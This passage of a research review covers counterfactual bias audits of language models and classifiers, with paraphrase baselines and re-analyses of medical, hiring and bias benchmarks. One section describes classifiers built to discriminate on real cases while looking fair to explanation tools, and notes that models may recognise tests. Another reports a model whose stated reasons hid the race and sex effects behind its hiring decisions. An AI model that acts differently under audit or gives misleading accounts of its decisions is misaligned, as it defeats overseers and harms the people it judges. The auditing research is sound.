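For the fall from 0.95 to 0.85, *P* is (0.95, 0.05), *Q* is (0.85, 0.15) and *M* is (0.90, 0.10). The two KL terms are 0.024 and 0.018, and the JSD is their average, 0.021.

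| Probability of "yes" | Does the answer flip? | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.85 | No | 0.021 |
| 0.52 to 0.48 | Yes | 0.001 |
| 0.95 to 0.05 | Yes | 0.714 |

The flip rate counts the second and third shifts equally and does not count the first, although the first is about 18 times as large as the second by JSD. In simulations, Yang and colleagues found that JSD was far better than the flip rate at detecting moderate effects. Its advantage is greatest when a model gives nearly everyone the same answer, because few probabilities are then close enough to one half to cross it.

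For each case, they subtract the JSD between original and paraphrase from the JSD between original and edit, then apply a one-sided paired *t*-test to these differences. The flip rate is a single number for the whole dataset, so they redraw the cases at random 1,000 times and count how often the edit's flip rate exceeds the paraphrase's.

Neither measure records the direction of a change. For that, they use a regression on log-odds, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], in which a rise of one unit takes a probability from 0.50 to 0.73. They code each swap as *d* = +1 if it turns a man into a woman and −1 if it turns a woman into a man, and fit

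Δᵢ = β*d*ᵢ + εᵢ

where Δᵢ is the log-odds after the swap minus the log-odds for the baseline version. The coefficient β is the average shift towards or away from an answer when the person becomes a woman. With equal numbers of swaps each way, any shift that editing causes regardless of direction cancels out.

### Controls

A comparison this strict might never detect an effect, so Yang and colleagues tested it on one that was certain to exist. They swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The swap changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer in 87% of cases and the 70B version's in 96%, which is 84 and 96 percentage points above the paraphrase baseline.

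The opposite check repeated the question with one year added to the patient's age, which should make no difference. In the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth, KL, showed a barely significant one (p = 0.046). The larger model showed no significant effect on any measure. In simulations with no true effect, the tests gave a false alarm 4.3% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%.

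Many auditors, including Young and Matthews, already make a simpler check by running the same input more than once. Yang and colleagues tested whether this is enough by drawing ten answers to each prompt in a set of triage cases. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers by more than the sampling noise between repeated runs. Only 2 of those 14 changes also exceeded the paraphrase baseline. The two tests use different statistics, so the different baselines may not explain the whole drop, but auditors clearly learn little about how a model reacts to new wording by rerunning the original input. Fixing the random draws used in generation removes the sampling noise but not the model's reaction to new wording.

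### MedPerturb

The triage cases came from *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which compared four language models with 36 medical students. For the part on gender and style, Llama 3 8B produced four altered versions of each of 100 patient descriptions, with the gender swapped, the gender removed, hedging words added ("maybe", "sort of") or colourful language added ("wow", "really"). Models and students answered three yes-or-no questions about whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic and needed tests or other resources. No student saw two versions of the same case.

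Gourabathina and colleagues measured stability by mutual information, which is high when the answer to the original predicts the answer to the altered version. Mutual information was significantly higher for the students than for the models on nearly every comparison. The researchers concluded that gender and style influence models more than clinicians, potentially because the models rely on those cues.

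Yang and colleagues repeated the model half of the study on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They compared four edits with the paraphrase baseline, using three questions and five measures on each model, for a total of 120 tests. To limit false alarms, they divided the 5% threshold by 12, the number of tests in each group (a Bonferroni correction). Only 5 of the 120 tests were significant, all for colourful language on the 8B model. Swapping or removing gender had no significant effect on any question.

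Even those five results are a little doubtful. Colourful rewrites changed a median of 53% of the tokens, and sometimes changed several times as many tokens as the original contained. GPT-5.2 often could not produce a paraphrase that long, so the baseline was somewhat too easy to beat, although the paraphrase reached at least 97% of its target for half the colourful rewrites.

The models may well be less stable than clinicians, a part of the original finding that the re-analysis leaves untouched. Gourabathina and colleagues compared models with people, and nobody has shown that the students would have reacted to paraphrases as much as the models did. But the explanation that the models were responding to gender lacks support. An audit that also gave the students the paraphrases would test both points.

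The explanation also affects what a developer should fix. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a training method that reduces differences in a model's responses to demographic groups by rewarding it on matched pairs of prompts. Testing the model on reworded pairs before and after this training would show whether it had become less sensitive to demographics or more consistent in general.

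### Q-Pain

*Q-Pain* (Logé, Dadey and colleagues, 2021) tested for bias in pain treatment. A clinical expert wrote 50 cases in which a doctor should offer medication, and the researchers paired each case with eight patient profiles, one for each combination of four races and two genders, with matching first names. They recorded the probability that GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, would answer "No" and so deny treatment. GPT-3's average probability of denial was 26.6% for Black women and 24.8% for white men. Of the 28 comparisons between profiles, 13 were significant after correction. GPT-2 mostly disadvantaged Asian men.

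In Yang and colleagues' replication with GPT-2, 5 of the 28 comparisons were significant, and Asian men again fared worst. But for 4 of those 5, paraphrasing one group's cases also changed the probability of denial significantly. Paraphrasing had a significant effect in 18 of the 28 comparisons overall.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Two effects can both be significant and differ greatly in size, so the result doesn't show that wording mattered at least as much as race. But it does show that paraphrasing alone can shift a model's answers in a consistent direction, which is a problem for the method. Yang and colleagues used a test here that detects only such shifts, so GPT-5.2's rewording systematically raised or lowered GPT-2's probability of denying treatment.

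They also ran the signed regression on GPT-2 and two newer Qwen models from Alibaba, looking for a shift against Black or Asian patients. One of 12 tests was significant, for Asian patients with GPT-2 against the fixed-sentence baseline, but it was no longer significant against the matched paraphrase. With only 50 cases, the tests could miss large effects. One estimate for Qwen3-8B was half a log-odds unit in favour of Black patients, yet it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The newer models may also have no such bias. In *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support*, Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024) ran the Q-Pain cases on eight models more recent than GPT-3 and, according to Yang and colleagues, found no significant overall bias.

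### DiscrimEval

The third audit covers a much wider range of decisions. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) had a language model write 70 scenarios that called for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan, a visa or parole. "Yes" was always the good outcome for the person concerned. The researchers filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races to produce a dataset of 9,450 questions, called DiscrimEval, and put the questions to Anthropic's Claude 2.0.

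Tamkin and colleagues' discrimination score is the average difference in log-odds of "yes" between a group and a white 60-year-old man. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups, and disfavoured people over 60. When names replaced the stated race and gender, the effects shrank, and the effect for Black people was no longer significant. The researchers then rewrote the scenarios in six other styles, including bulleted lists and sloppy typing. The effects varied in size but kept the same direction.

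Yang and colleagues compared 14 profiles with the same reference man on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The raw effects resembled Claude's. On the 70B model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00, and an age of 100 lowered them by 0.72. But none of the 14 contrasts exceeded the paraphrase baseline on any of the five measures in either model.

Yang and colleagues describe this as a re-analysis on a different model, not a contradiction of the Claude result. All five of their measures here also ignore direction, whereas Tamkin and colleagues averaged signed shifts. That difference alone could explain the null result.

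### How an unsigned comparison hides a tilt

Suppose an auditor gives a model the records of 1,000 men and asks whether to refer each man to a specialist. The auditor then makes two new versions of each original record, one that changes the man to a woman and one that only paraphrases the text.

| Edit | Referral lost | Referral gained | Flip rate | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man changed to woman | 100 | 50 | 15% | −5 points |
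| Paraphrase | 75 | 75 | 15% | 0 points |

The flip rates are equal, so comparing them shows no difference. But women lose a referral twice as often as they gain one, and McNemar's test gives a statistic of about 16, far above the significance threshold of 3.84. This imbalance may not show up in JSD either, because JSD is the same for a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 as for a fall from 0.5 to 0.4.

An unsigned measure needs much more data than a signed one to detect a consistent shift in one direction. Suppose that rewording shifts the log-odds of each case at random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a gender swap causes independent random shifts with the same spread but a mean of −0.5. The typical size of the shift (the root mean square) is then 1 for rewording and √(1 + 0.25), or about 1.12, for the swap. With 70 cases, as in DiscrimEval, a signed comparison of swap and paraphrase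 would give a *t* statistic of about 3 on average. A comparison of squared shifts, which is roughly what JSD measures when shifts are small, would give about 0.9, below the 1.7 or so that a one-sided test needs at the 5% level.

JSD also shrinks when a model is confident. A one-unit rise in log-odds produces a JSD of 0.041 when it moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but only 0.002 when it moves the probability from 0.982 to 0.993.

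The DiscrimEval re-analysis therefore leaves open whether Llama 3.1 favours Black applicants. Yang and colleagues recorded the log-odds for the reference, the contrast and the paraphrase in every scenario, so the signed comparison can be made without running the model again. For Claude 2.0, Tamkin and colleagues' conclusion has reasonable support, since random sensitivity to wording would be unlikely to shift the results in the same direction across seven writing styles.

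The hiring results of Gao and colleagues divide in the same way. Gemini-2.5-flash's decisions flipped almost equally in both directions, and a paraphrase might have caused as many flips. Claude 3 Haiku's flips favoured the woman more than three times as often as the man, which random instability would not produce. But the edits could still have produced this imbalance if they consistently changed something besides gender, for example if one set of names is rarer than the other. A result that measures the direction of flips therefore needs a baseline too, as the paraphrases in Q-Pain show.

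### Bias in Bios

When Yang and colleagues did use a signed test on a large dataset, they found a clear effect. The data came from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which trained classifiers to infer people's occupations from online biographies, with and without first names and pronouns. Within each occupation, the classifiers identified men and women correctly at different rates, and the gap correlated with the occupation's existing gender imbalance.

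Yang and colleagues selected 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, and asked two Qwen models to identify each person's profession. Changing the subject of a biography from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, and the reverse swap raised them by the same amount. A drop of that size would lower a 50% probability of "professor" to 38%. Such a result would be very unlikely to occur by chance (p < 10⁻²⁰).

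The models' log-odds were rarely close to zero, however. They varied across biographies with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so a shift of half a unit seldom changed the answer. For the larger model, the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did. The tilt is real but has very little effect in this task. It could matter more where a model's log-odds are often close to zero, as they may be with two similar job applicants.

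### Reading a null result

GPT-5.2's paraphrases may not keep the meaning exactly. A "fairly intense ache" is arguably worse than a "somewhat intense" one, and a triage model might be right to treat it differently. When a paraphrase changes the meaning, the baseline includes real effects as well as sensitivity to wording, so the audited edit needs a larger effect to exceed it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their test conservative. An effect that exceeds the baseline is therefore more credible, but one that falls short is harder to interpret.

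A null result is also compatible with effects an auditor would care about. In the MedQA comparison, the reported p-value implies that the true gap between the gender swap and the paraphrase is between about −1.8 and +3.4 percentage points. At the upper end, nearly a quarter of the flips after a gender swap would be in excess of the paraphrase baseline. Reporting this interval would be more informative than calling the two "statistically indistinguishable".

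The more sensitive tests, JSD and the regression, need the model's probabilities for each answer, which companies such as Anthropic do not provide for their models. An auditor of such a model can still count flips in each direction, or estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times.

### Is a flagged decision a biased one?

The comparisons so far concern averages, but a rejected applicant wants to know about one decision. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Jay Barach proposes scoring each candidate twice, the second time with protected attributes and their close proxies set to a privileged group's values, and flagging the decision if it changes. Barach calls these flags "sound" because each comes with an altered input that changed the outcome.

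Barach tested the method on logistic regression models trained on two public datasets, one of American incomes and one of criminal defendants. The claim is defensible for such models because their input is a row of numbers. An auditor can change the entry for sex and nothing else, and the same row always gets the same score. On the income data, the audit neutralises sex, race and age together, so a flag shows only their joint effect. In Barach's example, a rejected candidate's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3. The accompanying explanation attributes 9.8 points to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race. These figures come from a linear approximation of the model, so they leave much of the rise unexplained.

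Barach also says that the method works with any scoring system, but the claim fails for language models. A changed decision shows that the edit had an effect, but the cause may be the edit's wording rather than the attribute. The same rule would flag 14.9% of the small model's MedQA answers for gender, and it would also flag 14.1% after paraphrases that never mention gender.

Barach's own results suggest the reason is that almost any small change to the input can flip a close decision. Among the income decisions, closeness to the pass mark predicted which ones would flip with an AUC of 0.883, meaning that a randomly chosen flipped decision was closer to the mark than a randomly chosen unflipped one 88% of the time. Barach's measure of bias did better, at 0.963, but it is calculated from the same two scores that define a flip, so its higher AUC is not independent evidence that it detects discrimination.

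An auditor can learn more from a flag by running 20 matched paraphrases of the same application. If the decision changes in nine of them, it was already unstable. If it changes in none, the attribute is a much better explanation, although the true rate of change under paraphrasing could still be as high as 14%. The applicant has grounds for complaint in either case, because rejecting someone over a synonym is indefensible even though it isn't sex discrimination.

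### When every case shares the same wording

Using several paraphrases creates a statistical problem of its own. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) reports this problem in surveys of simulated people. A language model plays shoppers of different ages, jobs and incomes, and each shopper says yes or no to a product that a customer describes. To find out whether the shoppers prefer sneakers or boots, the researcher words each description in several ways and shows the same wordings to every shopper.

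Helm and Priebe checked the usual analysis by dividing 50 paraphrases of one request about sneakers into two groups, so any preference between the groups had to come from accidental differences in wording. A valid test should report a difference about 5% of the time. With 50 simulated shoppers, the sign test, which counts how many shoppers lean each way, reported a difference in 31% to 72% of samples for nine of the ten models, while the tenth model always answered "yes".

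The sign test treats the shoppers as independent, but an appealing phrase moves many of them in the same direction. Helm and Priebe write the log-odds that shopper *i* says yes to paraphrase *j* as

logit(*p*ᵢⱼ) = logit(*p*ᵢ) + *u*ⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where *p*ᵢ is the shopper's general inclination, *u*ⱼ is the effect of the wording on everyone and εᵢⱼ is its effect on that shopper alone. Adding shoppers averages out εᵢⱼ but leaves *u*ⱼ as it was. Fifty shoppers who read the same five sentences can be closer to five observations than to fifty.

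They solve this by averaging over the shoppers first, which leaves one difference between the products for each paraphrase. They then randomly reverse the signs of these differences many times and count how often the overall average is at least as large as the real one. When they compared sneakers with sneakers, this test found a difference in 2% to 8% of samples.

The test needs at least six paraphrases to produce a significant result at the 5% level. With five, the differences have only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs, and the two patterns in which all the signs agree always count as extreme, so an exact p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or 0.0625. Helm and Priebe recommend spending a fixed budget on more paraphrases instead of more shoppers or repeated questions.

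An auditor who runs 10,000 CVs with a single pair of names has the same problem. The large sample gives a very precise estimate of the effect of those two names but little evidence about other names, yet McNemar's test would treat the 10,000 pairs as independent evidence about gender. Yang and colleagues' matched paraphrases largely avoid this because each case gets its own paraphrase. The problem remains in their fixed-sentence baseline, where the same sentence goes in front of every case and its quirks affect them all.

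## Does it matter if an edited input would never occur in use?

Matching paraphrases to an edit doesn't help if the edited input describes a person who could not exist. The problem is easiest to see in tabular data, where the model receives a row of numbers instead of text. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on their age and years of employment. If an auditor takes the row of a 40-year-old with 20 years of employment and changes the age to 22, the new row describes someone who started work at age two.

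The auditor can leave the row like that, or redraw the years of employment to fit a 22-year-old. To see what each rule measures, imagine that all of the lender's applicants started work at 20 and never stopped. These two models then give every applicant the same score:

- Model A: 30 + 2 × years of employment
- Model B: 30 + 2 × (age − 20)

| Row | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original (aged 40, employed for 20 years) | 70 | 70 |
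| Age changed, employment left alone (22, 20) | 70 | 34 |
| Age changed, employment redrawn (22, 2) | 34 | 34 |

If the auditor leaves employment unchanged, the change of age has no effect on model A's score and lowers model B's by 36 points. This accurately describes what the two functions compute, because only B uses age. If the auditor redraws employment, the change lowers both scores by 36 points, which accurately describes how the models behave on real cases, since both score 22-year-olds 36 points below 40-year-olds.

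The difference between the functions matters when an applicant doesn't fit the pattern. A 40-year-old who spent 15 years raising children, and so has 5 years of employment, would get 40 from model A and 70 from model B. The impossible row was useful because it showed which model would penalise her.

Redrawing also differs from recomputing with a causal model because it follows correlations in both directions. If the auditor changed employment from 20 years to 2 and redrew the age, the applicant would become 22, even though length of employment does not affect age.

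### True to the model or true to the data

Explanation researchers have argued about these two rules mostly in connection with Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction among the features of the input. The calculation starts with no features known and reveals them one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the expected prediction when that feature is revealed, over all possible orders. At each step, the researcher can draw values for the unknown features from the whole dataset, ignoring the known features, or only from rows that fit the known features.

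*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for the first option with a small example. A function of two features returns the first, *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁. In the data, the two features are always equal, and both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1, which is ½ above the average.

- With draws from the whole dataset, revealing *x*₁ raises the expected output by ½ and revealing *x*₂ never changes it. The Shapley values are ½ and 0.
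- With draws from matching rows, whichever feature comes first raises the expected output from ½ to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets ¼.

The second calculation gives half the credit to a feature the function doesn't use, which Janzing and colleagues consider a mistake. They point out that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the corresponding facts are related in the world. The auditor can therefore set one input and leave the others alone, without a causal model of the world. In their experiments with linear functions, this rule came closer to the correct attributions. But they took the correct attributions from the functions' coefficients, so the test favoured the rule designed to recover them.

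Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither rule is right in general. Their first example is a model that predicts which borrowers will default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set them to their average values one at a time, starting with the top-ranked, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with rankings from the first rule, because the second also gave credit to features that the model barely used. A refused applicant wants to know about the lender's model, so here the explanation should be true to the model.

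Their second example is a search for the genes that determine how leukaemia cells respond to a drug. They simulated the response from 40 genes out of 1,000 and trained a sparse model, which tends to give weight to only one gene in a correlated group. Redrawing spread the credit over the whole group and recovered more of the 40. A biologist cares about the genes rather than this model, and so wants an explanation that is true to the data.

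A third example, from Chen and colleagues, is the most relevant to auditors. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Under the first rule, body mass index has no importance. Under the second, it has some, because it correlates with features the model does use. Similarly, an auditor who changes only the applicant's race will find no effect on a model that has no column for race, even if the model relies heavily on postcode. Redrawing the other columns to match the new race would expose that reliance. But the result would also include the effect of every legitimate feature that differs between the groups, so the auditor would still have to work out which features explain the difference in the model's output.

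### What models do where there are no data

We can easily see what models A and B do with an impossible row, but a trained model's output for such a row depends on how its learning method fills in regions without data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied this in a common test of feature importance, which shuffles one column of the dataset and measures how much the predictions worsen. They note that if the dataset had columns for sex and pregnancy, the test would give the model rows describing pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

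They simulated an outcome that depended on ten features with known weights, and gave two of the features a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks then appeared to rely on those two more than on three others with the same weight, and often more than on one with a weight 20% higher. Linear regression kept the correct order. In a simpler simulation with two features, the second had no influence on the outcome, but the random forest's predictions still changed with it in the corners of the feature space that had no training data. There, the forest averages over training cases that can be far from the row being predicted.

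An attribution that includes those corners is still accurate about the forest, but it describes behaviour that affects no real case. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, reports that Kjersti Aas and colleagues raised a similar objection in risk management, where leaving correlated features unchanged can produce implausibly large attributions.

Attributions can become absurd when they rely on inputs that would never occur in use. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a regression with interaction terms to Boston house prices and explained its predictions with SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values. For one house, the model predicted a price of about $6,000, in 1970s prices. SHAP attributed $448,000 to the property tax rate, after querying the model on rows for which it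 predicted prices as low as minus $1 million. The problem was much smaller for a random forest trained on the same data, so its severity depends on the model as well as the data.

As a remedy, Borgonovo and colleagues shuffle only the part of a feature that the other columns cannot predict, which keeps the new rows close to real ones. An auditor testing for age bias can more simply choose two ages that both fit the row. Someone with 20 years of employment can be 40 or 60, so the auditor can compare those ages without redrawing any values. No comparison that holds employment at 20 years can test how the model treats 22-year-olds.

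### A classifier that behaved well only under audit

Unrealistic test inputs also give a dishonest company a way to cheat. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, using data about criminal defendants, communities and borrowers. LIME and SHAP explain a decision by altering the input many times and observing the output. The researchers built classifiers that decided real cases entirely by race or sex but behaved innocuously on the artificial rows these tools generate, so the explanations pointed to harmless features. The deception worked because the artificial rows were easy to tell from real ones.

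Later researchers found defences. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) check whether a classifier's answers to the tool's queries are consistent with its answers to similar real cases. Their method detected the deception and recovered the concealed features. They also describe several other defences, most of which make the queries more realistic.

Slack and colleagues showed that a classifier can discriminate on every real input while treating everyone fairly on unrealistic ones. This matters even when nobody suspects fraud, because a language model may recognise a test without being designed to.

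### Changing only what must follow

An auditor who wants realistic rows needs a way to adjust some columns without disturbing the rest. *TabChange* (Dahal, Lei and colleagues, 2026) first measures how strongly the target attribute is related to every other column, using mutual information, which is zero when the two are independent. If no column scores above 0.1, TabChange changes only the target attribute.

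Otherwise, it trains three neural networks. An encoder compresses each row into a code, a discriminator predicts the attribute from the code, and a decoder rebuilds the row from the code and a stated value of the attribute. The encoder is trained to make the discriminator's predictions fail, so the code holds as little information as possible about, say, the person's sex. The decoder then has to rely on the stated value, and changing that value should alter only the columns that depend on it.

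Dahal and colleagues compared TabChange with two other generative methods on six real datasets and a synthetic one. They counted a counterfactual row as valid if it obeyed patterns mined from the dataset and no other method produced an acceptable row closer to the original. TabChange had the highest rate of valid rows in 8 of 11 tests with a single attribute. For race in a dataset of criminal defendants, 100% of its rows were valid, compared with 12.2% for the better of the other two methods. For sex in the Adult dataset of American census records, the figures were 63.9% and 32.8%.

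In five of those eight wins, however, TabChange had only flipped the attribute. It won three of the six tests where it used its neural networks and lost the other three. Two of those losses were large (1.5% against 97.4% for sex in a health insurance dataset, and 3.8% against 85.3% for age in a bank's marketing data). Flipping was not always safe either. In a German credit dataset, 55% of the rows with a flipped sex broke the mined patterns, even though no column had a mutual information above 0.04 with sex. TabChange still won that test because its rows stayed closest to the originals.

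Even a perfect version would leave the auditor to decide which other columns to change along with sex. The Adult dataset has a column for family role, and a woman listed as a "husband" is a contradiction in those records, so that entry has to change too. Another of the datasets includes height, which is also strongly associated with sex. But a woman can be as tall as the man in the original row, and if the auditor reduces her height, the audit will count any penalty for being short as an effect of sex. To measure a direct effect, the auditor should change only the columns that would otherwise be contradictory, even if the resulting row is unusual.

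### A plausible résumé in an implausible prompt

With a language model, both résumés in a pair can be plausible even though the prompt around them is unlike anything an employer would send. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took two earlier tests in which a simple instruction not to discriminate had been enough to remove bias, and added details that a real employer might include.

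The tests covered GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller open models, all since superseded. The main inputs were 111 real information technology résumés, with names and pronouns changed to signal race and sex. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, and the main results are averages across the four.

With the bare prompts, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some runs they also told the model to accept only candidates in about the top 10%. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. When the prompt described Meta, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B, one of the open models, grew from 2 points to 11.

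The details interacted in ways that would be hard to predict. With the Meta description, the three commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models had to give their reasoning first, and returned when the researchers also imposed the top-10% rule. (For that last test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone.) Karvonen and Marks suspected that the passages about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the bias, but removing them left gaps of similar size.

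The models' stated reasons did not reveal the influence of race or sex. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet reached different decisions on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's race and sex, but never mentioned either. It accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams, judging her government experience transferable, but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly on the grounds that he had no experience at a modern technology company.

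Part of the change between settings arises because the open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates in the bare prompts, which left little room for a gap. Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 87% to 40% in the realistic setting. An 11-point gap around 40% corresponds to a difference of about 0.46 in log-odds, and the same log-odds difference around 87% would produce a gap of about 5 points. The measured gap in the bare prompt was only 2 points, so the added context probably did increase the bias, but by less than the raw figures suggest. An auditor can avoid this problem by comparing log-odds, or by setting up the test so that the model accepts about as many candidates as the employer would.

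### Removing race and sex inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to correct the bias in the open models' activations. From a separate set of synthetic prompts, they computed the average activations for each group and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents race or sex. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. For an activation vector **v**, a direction **u** of length 1 and a midpoint *b*, the corrected vector is

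**v**′ = **v** − (**v**·**u** − *b*)**u**

They applied this at every layer and every token. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, two models lost less than half a point, and the two Gemma-3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7 points.

The correction also worked on résumés without names, which instead signalled race through membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Before the correction, the models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college is a compound treatment, since it also suggests prestige and region. But a correction derived from race alone shrank the gap, which is good evidence that the models were responding to race.

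The correction changed more than the gap, though. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B accepted 53.5% of candidates before the correction and 67.0% after it. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the removal of bias. But even if two equally sized groups were 12 points apart, moving one all the way to the other's rate would change the average by only 6 points. The correction must have made this model more lenient in general, perhaps because it pushed the activations into states that the model rarely enters in use.

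### Which background should an audit hold fixed?

An impossible row and a bare prompt cause different errors. With an impossible row, only the edited input is strange, and its strangeness may itself change the output. With a bare prompt, both inputs have the same strange context, so the comparison is fair, but its result may not hold in other contexts. If τ(*c*) is the effect of a name in context *c*, and *w*(*c*) is the share of real decisions made in that context, the effect in use is the sum of *w*(*c*)τ(*c*) over all contexts. A bare prompt measures τ for a context whose share may be close to zero.

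This limits what Gao and colleagues' hiring results can establish. They used 6,007 real job postings, but gave the models only the firm, title, location and date, and did not tell them how many candidates to accept. The race gaps they found, of about 3 points or less, are precise for that prompt but may not hold for others. The direction of a bias may also depend on context. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, notes that most audits find models favouring women, but that ChatGPT reproduced the male-oriented framing of some job advertisements when it judged candidates.

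More detail does not always reveal more bias. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 job roles, using job descriptions checked by experts. They found little or no bias from names, including Indian surnames associated with caste. Karvonen and Marks' prompts mostly lacked a detailed job description, so they were less realistic in that respect. The results might also differ because the studies used different models.

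Roy and colleagues conclude that an audit should cover the whole configured system, including its prompts and screening rules, not only the underlying model. An employer can do this by swapping the names in the prompts it actually sends. A researcher who wants to describe a model in general has to sample prompts from many employers. Adding more résumés under a single prompt does not replace that sampling, as with Helm and Priebe's paraphrases.

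## Can a language model write the other half of a pair?

A program can swap names and pronouns using a list, and the hiring audits described so far needed little more. But an auditor may also want to know whether a model responds to the religion discussed in a comment, the tone of a review or the length of an answer. These attributes are spread through the whole text, so auditors now often ask a language model to write the altered version.

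### Word lists and templates

Early tests of toxicity classifiers, which flag abusive comments online, filled in templates such as "I hate ⟨identity⟩". Templates are easy to control but don't look much like real comments. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, compared four ways of editing real comments. They took 200 non-toxic comments that mentioned Islam and tried to remove the mention. Three of the researchers rated the results. A good edit read fluently, no longer referred to Islam, stayed non-toxic and kept roughly the same meaning.

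| Method | Good edits |
|---|---|
| Delete every word on a list of Islam-related terms | 33.0% |
| Replace those words with Christian equivalents | 84.5% |
| Polyjuice, an earlier model for altering sentences | 10.5% |
| LaMDA, a Google language model, told to "make this not about Muslims" | 62.3% |

Deletion sometimes produced nonsense. One person was shocked that an article never mentioned "islam", "islamic" or "Muslim", and the edit removed all three words, leaving only empty quotation marks.

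Replacing words clearly beat the language model here, but the two methods were about equal on comments about Judaism, gay people and transgender people, though the researchers tried replacement on only 20 comments per topic. Replacement works poorly when people rarely name the majority group. For example, people write "transgender athletes" but usually call cisgender athletes just "athletes", so changing the phrase to "cisgender athletes" still brings transgender people to mind.

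A word list also restricts what the auditor can measure. Replacing Islam with Christianity only lets the auditor compare two religions, whereas LaMDA could remove religion altogether. The toxicity score fell by 0.08 on average after replacement and by 0.15 after LaMDA's edits. Fryer and colleagues suspect that the classifier scored any mention of religion as somewhat toxic, which an auditor who only swapped religions would miss.

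But LaMDA could also change too much. In one of the paper's examples, it turned a comment about headscarves into one about yarmulkes. It changed the "Muslim woman" to a "Jewish man" and inserted a missing "a". Because the two comments differ in sex and grammar as well as religion, an auditor couldn't attribute a difference in their scores to religion alone.

### Unrequested corrections

Newer models still make this kind of mistake. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o to change one attribute of a text, such as its sentiment, and "change *nothing* else". GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos anyway, and it could alter the tone, length or formatting. It often answered questions instead of rewriting them. It also struggled with texts that had no clear sentiment. For example, two rewrites turned a neutral question about folding clothes into one about whether they should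 be "frustratingly square".

Reber and colleagues studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. Developers train chatbots to produce high-scoring answers, so a reward model's quirks can spread to the chatbot. To show how much an unrequested correction can matter, the researchers chose an attribute that should not affect the score: whether a film review starts with a vowel.

| Version | Starts with a vowel? | Reward |
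|---|---|---|
| Original: "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr…" | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite: "Great to see some of my favorite stars…" | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite: "It was great to see some of my favorite stars…" | Yes | −5.6 |

The reward model scored the original lower because of its typos. An auditor who compares the original with the first rewrite will wrongly attribute the difference of −7.6 − (−5.6), or −2.0 points, to starting with a vowel. Both rewrites are spelled correctly, and the difference between their scores is −5.6 − (−5.6), or 0.

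### Why a second rewrite helps

The Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE) applies this comparison to a whole dataset. Let *R*(*y*) be the reward for a text *y*, and let *y*(1) and *y*(0) be perfect versions of *y* that differ only in whether they have the attribute. The effect to measure is τ = *R*(*y*(1)) − *R*(*y*(0)).

The rewriter cannot produce the perfect version *y*(*w*). It produces an imperfect one, Re(*y*, *w*), and the rewrite error is the difference this makes to the reward:

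ε = *R*(Re(*y*, *w*)) − *R*(*y*(*w*))

Take a text that already has the attribute, so that *y* = *y*(1). A single rewrite removes the attribute and introduces an error ε₀. The original minus the rewrite is then

*R*(*y*) − *R*(Re(*y*, 0)) = τ − ε₀

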